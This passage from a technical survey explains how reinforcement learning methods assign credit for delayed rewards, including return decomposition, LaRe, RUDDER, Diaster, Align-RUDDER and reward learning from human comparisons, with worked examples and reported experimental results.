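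The strength of the penalty on the switches matters a great deal. On Swimmer, with no penalty on the connections from state to reward, the model kept 78% of the state variables and reached a return of 159 after a million steps. The best setting tested kept 66% and reached 262. A penalty ten times stronger kept only 17%, and the return fell back to 158. Returns at these last two settings varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 94 and 90, so it is uncertain which setting is best.

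Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the returns determine the step rewards and the connections between variables. One assumption is that no hidden variable influences more than one observed variable. The proof can't apply to every task, since in the example with the key and the door, two different sets of step rewards give the same return for every episode.

Qu and colleagues get the restriction from a language model instead. Their method, LaRe, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and the meaning of each number in the state. GPT-4o writes five candidate Python functions that compute a few factors relevant to performance, then combines them into one. LaRe runs this function on random states and returns any error messages to GPT-4o until the code works. It then trains a small network to convert the factors into a step reward, using ordinary least squares on the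 returns.

In HumanoidStandup, a simulated person has to get up from the floor and remain standing. The generated functions reduced the 376 numbers in the simulation's state to an average of 5.6 factors, such as the height of the torso and the force applied at the joints. The average correlation with the true step reward was 0.49 for these factors, up from 0.20 for the original numbers. It rose from 0.22 to 0.53 on HalfCheetah, but only from 0.01 to 0.12 in a chase game with six agents.

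All the functions ran when their code was checked, but without the check they ran in only 40% of cases on these two robot tasks and in none on a navigation task with six agents. Code that runs can still be wrong, as in one published function for HumanoidStandup. It includes a factor for keeping the torso upright, calculated as 1 minus the sum of the absolute values of four orientation numbers. These numbers form a unit quaternion, which describes the torso's rotation, and the factor is 0 both when the torso is upright and when it is exactly upside down. The regression can learn to give such a factor little weight, but it cannot recover information the function leaves out.

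LaRe outperformed the earlier decomposition methods on the four MuJoCo tasks. On some tasks, its policies also did better than policies trained on the true step rewards. Qu and colleagues attribute this to factors such as stability, which the true reward does not include. The learned reward was probably easier to learn from, as a well-shaped reward can be. It cannot have described the goal better than the true reward, because Qu and colleagues judged the policies by their true return.

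Much of LaRe's information comes from the prompt and the language model, not from the scores. In one test, Qu and colleagues replaced the reward network with a simple sum of the factors and used the scores only to decide whether each factor counted as positive or negative. This version still performed better than training on the delayed return. For HumanoidStandup, the prompt already specified that the robot should stand up, stay up and avoid excessive force, which covers much of what the true reward measures. LaRe therefore requires some of the knowledge needed to write a reward by hand, although the engineer does not have to choose the weights.

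### Twelve decisions and one weekly score

The shortage of scores is most severe when the learner has to adapt to a single person. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed for ADAPT, a trial with people in cardiac rehabilitation that was planned to start in autumn 2026. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, a phone app decides whether to suggest physical activity. Once a week, the participant fills in a questionnaire about how they feel about being active. Each score therefore covers twelve decisions, and a participant provides at most about 36 scores over the trial.

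The system estimates a reward for each decision as a weighted sum of about twenty features. These include the person's recent activity, how often the app has sent suggestions, and the suggestion's estimated effect on the number of steps walked in the next four hours. Some evidence, such as how much the person expects to enjoy their next activity, arrives only once a day, so a preliminary regression divides it between the morning and afternoon decisions.

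To find the weights η, the system minimises

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{w} \Big( R_w - \sum_{j=1}^{12} x_{w,j}^\top \eta \Big)^2 + (\eta - \eta_0)^\top V_0^{-1} (\eta - \eta_0)$$

where R_w is the weekly reward, x_{w,j} contains the features of decision j in week w, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is ridge regression with one important change. The estimates shrink towards η₀, the weights that best fit participants in an earlier trial, instead of towards zero. The matrix V₀ records how much each weight varied between those participants. A weight that was similar for everyone stays close to its earlier value, while one that differed widely can adapt more to the new person.

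Liu and colleagues tested the design in a simulator based on 28 participants from the earlier trial. They ran 200 simulated trials, each with 75 people over 36 weeks, and compared several learning algorithms with sending suggestions at random half the time. The standard algorithm did no better than random sending. Adding potential-based shaping, with the person's estimated view of the app's usefulness as the potential, did not improve it. Only the version that combined shaping with redistribution of the weekly reward beat random sending. The gain was small when suggestions had a weak or moderate effect, and clear when the effect was strong.

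This test favours the learning system, because the simulator relies on the same expert diagram of what influences what. To create the strong effect, the researchers amplified the path from suggestions through walking to the weekly score, and walking is one of the features the regression uses to assign credit. If the diagram is wrong for real patients, the system could credit the wrong decisions.

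## Crediting steps by changes in the predicted return

Regression on the return gives each kind of step a fixed reward, wherever in an episode it occurs. RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, instead tracks how the expected result changes during each episode. It trains a network to predict the final return from the steps taken so far. The reward for a step is the change in this prediction once the network has seen the step:

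$$\tilde r_h = g(\tau_{1:h}) - g(\tau_{1:h-1})$$

Here τ with index 1:h stands for the first h steps of an episode, and g is the predicted return.

Suppose the three episodes in the small example are equally common. Before the first step, the best prediction is the average return, 2. After A it is still 2, because half the episodes that begin with A return 3 and the other half return 1. The prediction then rises to 3 if the agent takes B, or falls to 1 if the agent takes C. Episodes that begin with B always return 2, so the prediction stays at 2 throughout.

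| Episode | Prediction at the start, after one step and after two | Credit for the first step | Credit for the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 2, 2, 3 | 0 | +1 |
| A then C | 2, 2, 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B then C | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each episode's credits add up to its return minus 2. RUDDER adds the missing 2 to the first step's reward in every episode, so the rewards add up to the return and no first step gains an advantage over another.

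### How the credits differ from regression's rewards

With all three scores, regression finds the true rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. RUDDER's credits differ because they depend on the earlier steps. C gets a credit of −1 after A, because the agent could have taken B instead and does so half the time. It gets 0 after B, because C always follows B in these data and the prediction already accounts for it.

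The credits also depend on the policy that collected the data. Suppose the agent learns to follow A with B nine times out of ten. The prediction after A rises to 2.8, so the credit for B is now only 0.2 and the credit for C is -1.8. B is still better than C by 2, but most of the reward for taking B has moved to A.

This makes RUDDER extrapolate less than regression to episodes outside its training data. Regression predicts a return of 4 for "B then B" because it assumes that B is worth 2 anywhere. RUDDER gives A and B equal credit as first steps, so the agent has to try "B then B" to find out that it is better. On the other hand, RUDDER does not assume that the return is a sum. Its network reads the whole sequence, so it can learn that a key is valuable only if the agent later reaches the door.

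### Why the best policy stays the same

The credits in an episode add up to the last prediction, because all the earlier predictions cancel. The last prediction may differ from the real return, either because the network is inaccurate or because the score is noisy, so RUDDER adds the difference as a correction at the end of the episode. Every episode then keeps its original return, however bad the predictions are, so every policy keeps its expected return and the same policies remain optimal. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two tasks return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both.

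When the credits are summed over an episode, the predictions cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping. But the predictions can depend on the whole history, and the credits replace the final reward instead of adding to it.

Bad predictions can still slow learning down, because they leave much of the reward in the correction at the end. At the other extreme is what Arjona-Medina and colleagues call an optimal redistribution, in which the credits still to come average zero after every step. The small example has this property: after A, the next credit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. They prove that a redistribution is optimal exactly when the average credit for each step is the difference between consecutive Q-values:

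$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_h] = Q(s_h, a_h) - Q(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

The Q-values here are those of the original task under the policy that collected the data, and the average is over episodes that contain this pair of consecutive steps. When the only reward is the final score, the Q-value of a step is the expected return of the whole episode. If future credits average zero, the credits given so far must add up to that expected return, so each new credit equals the change in expected return since the previous step.

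Because the expected credit from later steps is zero, the agent can compare the actions in a state without looking ahead, by averaging the immediate credit each one has received. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that these averages differ from the original Q-values by the same amount for every action in the state, so the advantages are unchanged.

This could save many episodes. In the earlier example of an action followed by 100 random rewards, the agent needed about 200 tries of each action. With perfect predictions, each random step would be credited with its own luck, and one try of each action would be enough. But the network must first learn those predictions from scored episodes, so RUDDER saves episodes only if learning to recognise the patterns behind the later luck takes less data than averaging the luck out.

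The future credits average zero only under the policy that collected the data. Once the agent in the small example always takes B after A, it gets another +1 from the old credits after every A. It must then either account for future credits again or retrain the network on new episodes. RUDDER retrains the network, updating its predictions as the policy changes.

### Advantages and Q-values as rewards

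The difference between two consecutive Q-values has two parts:

$$Q(s_h, a_h) - Q(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1}) = \big[V(s_h) - Q(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})\big] + \big[Q(s_h, a_h) - V(s_h)\big]$$

The first bracket is luck, meaning whether the environment moved to a better or worse state than expected. The second is the advantage of the action the agent then took. Since the luck averages to zero, the advantage alone might work as a step reward.

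Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it would, and that the advantages can come from any policy, even a bad one. Let μ be that policy and J the expected return. If the advantages of μ serve as the step rewards, the expected total for any other policy π is

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

Each advantage measures how much the expected return changes when π chooses one action and μ chooses all later ones. Adding up these changes over an episode gives the difference in expected return between μ and π. Since J(μ) does not depend on π, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest return.

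Q-values do not have this property. Jia and colleagues show this with a two-step task. The agent first moves to room b or room c and gets no reward for the move. In room b, the good action earns 1 and the bad one earns 0. In room c, they earn 2/3 and 1/2. The best policy goes to b and earns 1. Let μ be a policy that goes to b but takes the bad action in either room.

| Step | True reward | Q-value under μ | Advantage under μ |
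|---|---|---|---|
| Go to b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to c | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Good action in b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad action in b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good action in c | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Bad action in c | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Total for b, then the good action** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| **Total for c, then the good action** | **2/3** | **7/6** | **2/3** |

An agent that maximises the sum of the Q-values goes to c and earns 2/3, a third less than it could have. The Q-values count part of the reward twice. They credit the move to c with 1/2, because μ would collect that much there, and then credit the action in c with its full reward. The advantages subtract the 1/2 already credited, which leaves 1/6 for the good action. RUDDER's credits avoid double counting in the same way, and in this deterministic task, perfect predictions would give exactly the advantages in the table.

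In practice, the advantages have to be estimated, for example by restarting the environment from a particular step, letting μ finish the episode many times, and averaging the results. Jia and colleagues prove that estimation errors reduce the final policy's return by an amount that grows at most in proportion to the horizon and to the typical size of the error. The loss can also be larger if the data rarely include the steps that other policies would take.

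### Explaining away

A network can predict the return perfectly by the end of every episode and still produce useless credits. In the task with the key and the door, each state includes whether the agent is holding the key, and the last state also shows whether the door is open. A network that takes whole states as input can therefore predict the return from the last state alone, without using the moment when the agent picked up the key. Its prediction then changes only at the end, so the reward is as delayed as before. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away, because the later states account for the return and leave no credit for the action that caused it.

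RUDDER avoids this by giving the network the differences between consecutive states instead of the states themselves. The entry for the key is then nonzero only at the step when the agent picks it up. To predict the return, the network has to detect this event and retain it. RUDDER uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and stores information in memory cells. The training loss also includes a smaller penalty for errors in the predictions at earlier steps, which trains the network to respond to important events as soon as they happen.

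The memory also reduces noise in the rewards. A network without memory predicts the return afresh from each state, with a slightly different error each time, and the differences between these errors would become rewards for steps that did nothing. An LSTM's prediction tends to stay the same unless something new enters its memory, so most of its error cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the next.

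The predictions can be useful before they are accurate. The RUDDER project began with a failed attempt to use an LSTM as an ordinary value function. Arjona-Medina and colleagues later found that RUDDER solved an artificial task while the network's predictions were still too poor to serve as value estimates. The network first learns the largest jumps in expected return, which mark the steps that matter, because learning them reduces its error the most.

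### Tests on games and artificial tasks

One of the artificial tasks, called The Choice, isolates the effect of noise that comes after a decision. The agent makes a single choice and then moves at random between "charged" and "neutral" states. Visits to charged states change the final score, but their effect averages zero, while the better choice earns a fixed bonus. With a delay of 10 steps, RUDDER needed an average of 3,520 episodes to learn the right choice, compared with 10,921 for Monte Carlo. With a delay of 50 steps, RUDDER needed 3,884 and Monte Carlo 73,243. Q-learning that blended look-aheads of different lengths was slower still, needing 466,531 episodes with a delay of 40.

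Over this range of delays, Monte Carlo's learning time rose roughly in proportion to the delay, as one would expect if each extra random step adds the same amount of noise. RUDDER's learning time hardly changed, so its lead over Monte Carlo was already large without growing exponentially with the delay, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest it does.

In another task, Trace-Back, only the first two moves of a 20-step episode matter. The correct pair loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately and nothing more. Two versions of RUDDER learned the task in about 1,050 and 1,160 episodes, compared with about 187,000 for the same kind of Q-learning. Potential-based shaping took about 36,000 episodes at best, even though its potentials came from RUDDER's own network. The comparison leaves out Monte Carlo, which would solve this task very quickly,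 according to the paper's appendix.

The tests on Atari video games were harder, and the results were more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used algorithm for improving a policy, and compared it with PPO alone on 52 games. Both versions used the same exploration strategy and trained on 200 million frames per game, with three runs each. To limit the damage from bad predictions, the program reduced the weight of the redistributed reward as the prediction error grew, down to zero when the error was a fifth of the largest return seen so far.

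RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and had the higher final score in 29, only slightly more than half. But the gains were large in the four games the researchers selected for their long delays. In one of these, Solaris, the final score rose from 616 to 1,827. The table shows the other three and four games in which RUDDER did worse.

| Game | Final score, PPO alone | Final score, PPO with RUDDER | The researchers' explanation |
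|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 | Credit for steering the ball towards the pins |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 | Credit for surfacing to refill oxygen |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 | Credit for approaching the treasure |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 | False credits |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 | Overfitting to the first levels |
| Breakout | 430 | 352 | Slow learning by the network |
| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 | Explaining away |

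The result for Hero shows that false credits can keep an algorithm from finding the best policy, even though they are guaranteed not to change which policy is best. Double Dunk shows that the remedy for explaining away is incomplete. On Atari, the network received the current frame as well as the difference between frames, so it could still get some information from later states. In Montezuma's Revenge, both versions scored zero because the agent never found a reward to redistribute.

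### Comparisons with newer methods

Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, tested RUDDER on a version of the watch-repair problem that Arjona-Medina and colleagues had used as an illustration. The agent sees one of four brands and decides whether to repair the watch. Repairing is profitable for only two of the brands. The sale comes 50 steps later, after random delivery conditions have affected the profit. RUDDER took an average of 3,327 episodes to reach 95% correct decisions, while Selvakumar's method took 1,532, a statistically significant difference. Both methods reached this level in all 20 runs.

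The new method assigns credit without training a network, by counting how often each part of the state changes after each action. These counts show that only the record of whether the watch is repaired depends on the agent's actions. The method then compares the average profit with and without a repair for each brand. In 19 of the 20 runs, it finished after 1,196 to 1,221 episodes. This range is probably narrow because of the set-up, since the method begins with a fixed number of random trials and Selvakumar measured success over the last 750 episodes. The test shows that simple counting can beat RUDDER when the state has five components and one decision matters. It is less informative about tasks with images or long chains of decisions, where such counts are impractical.

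On the MuJoCo robot tasks, RUDDER generally learned more slowly than randomized return decomposition, and *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* reports that its method, Diaster, outperformed RUDDER on all seven tasks it tested. These tasks are probably a poor match for RUDDER because the episodes are long and the expected return has few large jumps for the network to find, since a running robot earns a little reward at every step.

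### Cutting the episode in two

Diaster combines ideas from RUDDER and from regression. It cuts an episode at a random point c and trains a network F to give each part a reward, so that the two rewards add up to the return. The loss for one episode is

$$\big(F(\tau_{1:c}) + F(\tau_{c+1:H}) - R(\tau)\big)^2$$

Sometimes the cut falls before the first step, so F has to predict the return of the whole episode. Because F reads each part as a sequence, the reward for a part does not have to be the sum of separate step rewards. Each episode can be cut in many places, so a single score provides many training examples, although they all rely on that same score.

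As in RUDDER, the credit for a step is the change in F from adding that step to the ones before it. But F estimates how much of the return the agent has earned so far, while RUDDER's network predicts the return of the whole episode, including steps the agent has not yet taken.

In the small example, Diaster cuts each episode in the middle, which gives the same three equations as regression, so F(A) = 1, F(B) = 2 and F(C) = 0. For "A then B", F is 1 after the first step and 3 after the second, so the reward is 1 for A and 2 for B. These are the true rewards, whereas RUDDER gave 0 and +1. In longer episodes, each part usually contains many steps, and Diaster differs from regression.

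The credits can still depend on the history, so they are awkward for algorithms that assume the reward depends only on the current state and action. Diaster therefore trains another network to predict the credit from the state and action alone, which averages over the different histories. If F fits the returns closely, the resulting Q-values differ from the true ones by an amount that depends almost entirely on the state, so they rank the actions correctly. Training on the raw credits instead lowered performance on all four tasks tested.

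The experiments also varied the number of cuts. With no cuts, F is trained only to predict the total, so it may not divide the return sensibly. With a cut after every step, the method becomes ordinary regression and can't use the order of the steps. Neither extreme performed acceptably on the four tasks tested, and one or five cuts worked best. In the main comparison, with five runs per task, Diaster learned faster than randomized return decomposition and equal sharing on most of the seven tasks, but slightly slower on HumanoidStandup. As in the earlier MuJoCo tests, the hidden return was a true sum of step rewards, so the results do not show whether F's extra flexibility helps when the return is not a sum.

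### Learning from a few demonstrations

RUDDER's network needs many episodes, including some with high returns, but in a difficult task the agent may almost never achieve a high return. People can supply successful demonstrations, but usually only a few. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, a technique biologists use to compare proteins. It places related sequences side by side, inserting gaps where necessary, so that their shared parts line up. Parts important to a protein's function tend to be the same in different species. Similarly, the steps a task requires should appear in every successful demonstration, even if the demonstrations differ in between.

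The method works as follows:

1. Group similar changes of state into events, such as gaining a particular item, and rewrite each demonstration as a sequence of events.
2. Set the scores for alignment so that matching two identical events earns points, with more points for rare events, and matching different events usually loses some.
3. Align the demonstrations to maximise the total score.
4. Build a profile that records how strongly each event belongs at each position.
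5. Align each new episode with the profile after every step, and use the change in the alignment score as the reward for that step.

A scaling factor makes the rewards add up to the right return on average over the demonstrations, while a correction at the end of each episode, as in RUDDER, makes the total exact for every episode.

Patil and colleagues first tested this in a corridor where the agent has to collect a key and open a chest. They trained alignment and the LSTM on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and checked whether each method gave the important steps more than the average reward for their episode. Alignment did so 96% of the time, and the LSTM 46%. With ten or fewer demonstrations, Align-RUDDER also learned in fewer episodes than RUDDER and three methods designed to learn from demonstrations in two larger grid worlds with four and eight rooms.

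The researchers then tested the method on the video game Minecraft, where mining a diamond requires a long series of steps to gather materials and make tools. The only reward was for the diamond. The method identified 31 sub-tasks from the ten shortest successful demonstrations, and the researchers trained a separate agent for each, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The combined system obtained a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. Even this low rate requires the agents to succeed at each sub-task about 80% of the time, because they must complete all 31 in a row. The test does not show how much the redistributed reward contributed, since the imitation training and the division into separate agents also helped.

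Alignment depends on the demonstrations sharing a strategy. If two players reach the goal in entirely different ways, they may have no events in common. Alignment also works best with about 20 kinds of event or fewer, because with many more, a good alignment is hard to distinguish from a chance one. Grouping events more coarsely reduces the number of kinds but can merge a crucial event with an irrelevant one. When the alignment fails completely, the correction gives the whole return at the end, and the agent must again learn from a single delayed reward.

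## Fitting step rewards from human comparisons

Regression and RUDDER both start from a score for each episode, which comparisons do not provide. The usual way to turn comparisons into step rewards comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used non-experts' comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games.

### The standard procedure

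The method trains a policy and a separate reward network, which outputs a reward for each step. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it on the learned rewards.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from the recorded episodes, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or says that they can't be compared. The program discards answers of the last kind.
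3. The reward network trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward network minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^+,\,\sigma^-)} \log \hat P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-)$$

where σ⁺ is the clip the person preferred, σ⁻ is the other clip, and P̂ is the Bradley–Terry probability of that choice, calculated from R̂, the sum of the predicted step rewards in each clip. A tie counts as half a choice each way.

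People sometimes make mistakes even on pairs where the Bradley–Terry model predicts almost none, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random. The predicted probability of either choice then never rises above 95%. If someone rejects a clip that the network rates 10 points higher, this assumption cuts the loss from about 10 to about 3, so a single mistake distorts the rewards less.

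On eight robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. A typical comparison took a person three to five seconds. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task that had no reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game.

Collecting comparisons throughout training was important. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the network learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

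### The same sum with a different loss

Return decomposition and preference learning both fit a sum of step rewards. They differ in what they compare the sum with.

| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | The sum of step rewards in an episode | The difference between the sums for two clips |
| Loss for one label | (R − R̂)² | −log P̂, where P̂ is the predicted chance of the actual choice |
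| Push on each step's reward in gradient descent | 2(R − R̂), the same for every step | 1 − P̂ upwards for every step in the preferred clip, and the same amount downwards in the other |

The last row shows why both methods have to solve credit assignment. Suppose a robot walks well and then stumbles, and someone rejects the clip because of the stumble. The loss lowers the reward for each good step as much as for the stumble. The network can learn the difference only if similar good steps also appear in clips that people preferred.

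In the small example, suppose the learner starts with a reward of zero for A, B and C, and people have judged each pair of episodes equally often. It then predicts a 50% chance for every choice, but the observed frequencies are 88%, 73% and 73%.

- "A then B" beats "A then C" 88% of the time. A is on both sides, so its pushes cancel. B moves up by 0.38 and C moves down by 0.38.
- "A then B" beats "B then C" 73% of the time. A moves up by 0.23 and C moves down by 0.23.
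- "B then C" beats "A then C" 73% of the time. B moves up by 0.23 and A moves down by 0.23.

In total, B rises by 0.61, C falls by 0.61 and A stays the same. Updates continue until the predictions match the frequencies, at A = 0, B = 1 and C = −1. The gaps between the rewards are correct, but each reward is 1 too low because of the shared constant.

Even then, the loss averages 0.51 per comparison, because no reward function can predict when a noisy judge will err. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. If people had judged each pair only once and had always picked the better episode, the loss would have no minimum, because doubling the rewards would make every correct prediction more confident and so always reduce the loss. In practice, a penalty on large network weights keeps the rewards from growing without limit.

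### Short clips or whole episodes

A comparison of two 1,000-step episodes spreads one judgement over 2,000 steps, while a comparison of two 25-step clips spreads it over 50. If each clip were a single step, there would be no need to work out which steps in a clip led to the judgement. But when the 2017 researchers tried single frames on the robot tasks, they found they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

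Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. People needed some time to understand the situation in even a very short clip, and beyond that, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore chose about the shortest length at which this growth began. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier studies that used whole episodes, using less than ten times as much human time.

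Clips can also be too short for learning to succeed. In *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2022) tested their own method and PEBBLE, a version of the standard procedure that needs fewer comparisons, on a simulated agent that had to cross an 8-by-8 grid. Neither method learned a reward that led the agent to the goal when clips were three or five steps long, but their own method did when clips were eight or twelve steps long.

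A short clip also leaves out what happens next, which people may take into account. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. One clip ends just before the crash, so it contains no penalty. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape, which carries a small penalty. The standard model compares clips only by the sum of the rewards inside them, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. It therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip, though most would presumably prefer the second.

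### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{h} \big[ V^*(s_h) - Q^*(s_h, a_h) \big]$$

V* and Q* are the value and Q-value under the best policy. The chance that a person prefers one clip to another is a logistic function of the difference in regret between the clips, and people tend to prefer the clip with less regret.

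Suppose each step earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps directly away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The steps towards the goal have no regret. Each step away has a regret of 2, one point for the wasted step and one for the extra step needed to undo it. That clip's total regret is 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the clip that approaches the goal.

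Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on regret determine the optimal policies if there are unlimited comparisons of all possible clips of a given length. Clips with zero regret rank highest, and these are exactly the clips in which every action is optimal. The ranking therefore identifies the optimal actions in each state, even if the judges never make mistakes.

Judging by regret resolves the earlier problem of the gamble that loses 10 or wins either 9 or 11. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is the right decision, and a judge who follows regret prefers it to the safe choice even when it loses. If a win is worth 9, the same judge always prefers the safe choice. Regret also resolves the problem of the shared constant, because a constant that changes the best policy also changes the regrets.

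Partial return has a further weakness if clips are one step long, because the choices then contain no information about the discount factor. Most training of language models on comparisons has this weakness because it treats a whole answer as a single step. The weakness matters less if the engineer already knows which discount factor to use.

Under the regret model, V* and Q* change whenever the learned reward does, and finding them exactly means solving the whole task again. Knox and colleagues approximate them instead. They work out in advance what each policy in a set would typically encounter, such as how many coins or roadblocks, and then use the current reward to find the best policy in the set. This is easy when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but harder when it is a neural network.

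Knox and colleagues tested the two models on the human comparisons from their delivery game. They had taught the 50 workers the game's true rewards, in dollars, so they could calculate each clip's partial return and regret. On held-out comparisons, the average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the models typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 54% and 57%. Regret predicted the choices better, but both models left most of the variation unexplained. The game involved no chance, so the test doesn't show whether people would prefer a good bet that lost.

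The regret model also produced nearly optimal policies more often when data were scarce (about 18 to 90 comparisons). With about 180 or more comparisons, both models always did so, although the regret model's policies usually still had a slightly higher return.

Using the wrong model may do less harm than this suggests. A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of the best policy's advantages, so the regret model has the same form as the standard one, with advantages in place of rewards. If people judge by regret and the network can represent these advantages, the standard procedure learns them as its step rewards. Jia and colleagues proved that training on advantages leads to the same best policy. The exception is again the shared constant, which can change which policy is best if episodes vary in length.

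In some tasks, comparing whole episodes avoids the choice between the return and regret models. If nothing is random and both episodes start in the same state and run to the end, they differ by the same amount in regret as in return. In the small example, the best policy takes B twice, so "A then B", "B then C" and "A then C" have regrets of 1, 2 and 3, and both models predict the same preference probabilities of 73%, 73% and 88%. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, chose whole episodes for this reason, although one of their tasks lasts 5,760 steps. They suspect that the difficulty of assigning credit over whole episodes explains some of the noise in their results.

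### Teaching people to follow the model

Researchers can try to influence people to compare clips the way a preference model assumes, instead of looking for a model that better fits people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret, trained people to calculate one of them, or changed only the wording of the question. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" In the wording test, they instead asked which path had better immediate outcomes, for partial return, or which path reflected better decision-making, for regret.

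| Change | Target model | People (changed / control) | Did choices fit the model better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Number on the screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training in the same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
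| Training in a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the number on the screen had a clear effect, but it requires the true reward, which nobody has in practice. Training people on partial return made their choices more consistent with the partial return model but made the learned reward worse. The researchers attribute this to the model's identifiability problems, which remain however carefully people judge. Training on regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because the calculation tired people out. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return.

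The last column is weaker evidence than the one before it, because the researchers judged it by eye from performance curves. In one case the learned reward improved even though people's choices had not moved towards the model, which suggests that groups of ten are too small to be conclusive. Changing the question is the easiest option, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleportation, one question was designed to promote a third model, which is based on a clip's outcome and the value of its final position, but it significantly shifted choices towards regret instead.

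### Turning comparisons into returns first

Another approach is to estimate a return for each episode from the comparisons and then apply return decomposition. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, introduced a method of this kind, and Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, refined it. The learned reward is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a step, such as whether an aircraft is below a certain altitude. Each possible end point, called a leaf, has its own reward. The refined method works as follows:

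1. Fit one number to each episode so that the Bradley–Terry model predicts the comparisons as well as possible. These numbers are the estimated returns.
2. Divide each estimated return equally among the steps of its episode, and set each leaf's reward to the average share of the steps that fall into it.
3. Add questions one at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the number of comparisons that the tree predicts wrongly.
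4. Remove questions that do not help.

In the small example, if the lowest return is set to zero, the comparisons give estimated returns of 2 for "A then B", 1 for "B then C" and 0 for "A then C". Equal sharing then gives 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, before a final rescaling. The order is right, but the gaps are a quarter of their true size, as they were when equal sharing used the real scores. Bewley and colleagues kept this crude rule because it had proved more robust than several more sophisticated ones. The third step also tests the rewards against the comparisons, a check that plain equal sharing lacks.

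One study compared rewards learned by trees and by neural networks on three simulated flying tasks, using 1,000 comparisons from a simulated judge. It measured the performance lost by using each learned reward, on a scale from 0% for an agent with the true reward to 100% for a random agent. The median losses on the three tasks were 12%, 4% and 5% for trees, and 0%, −3% and 1% for neural networks. A negative loss means that the agent did better than with the true reward.

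In return for this loss, people can read the tree and find its mistakes. On a task where one jet had to chase another, the best tree had 17 leaves. It correctly penalized flying below an altitude of 50, but it had not learned that the ideal distance between the jets was 20. One leaf contained a single step, in which the jets were far apart. Its reward was high because the step came from one of the best episodes, and equal sharing had given it credit for the rest of that episode. A neural network can make the same kind of mistake, but it would be much harder to spot.

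### Adding a target for each step

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, keep the neural network and the cross-entropy loss but add an explicit rule for dividing the credit. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, also trains a world model, a Transformer that predicts the next state from the steps before it. A Transformer gives each earlier step an attention weight, which determines how much that step contributes to the prediction. Hindsight PRIOR treats these weights as a measure of importance and uses them to redistribute the clip's predicted return:

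$$L = L_{\text{comparisons}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( \hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat R \big)^2$$

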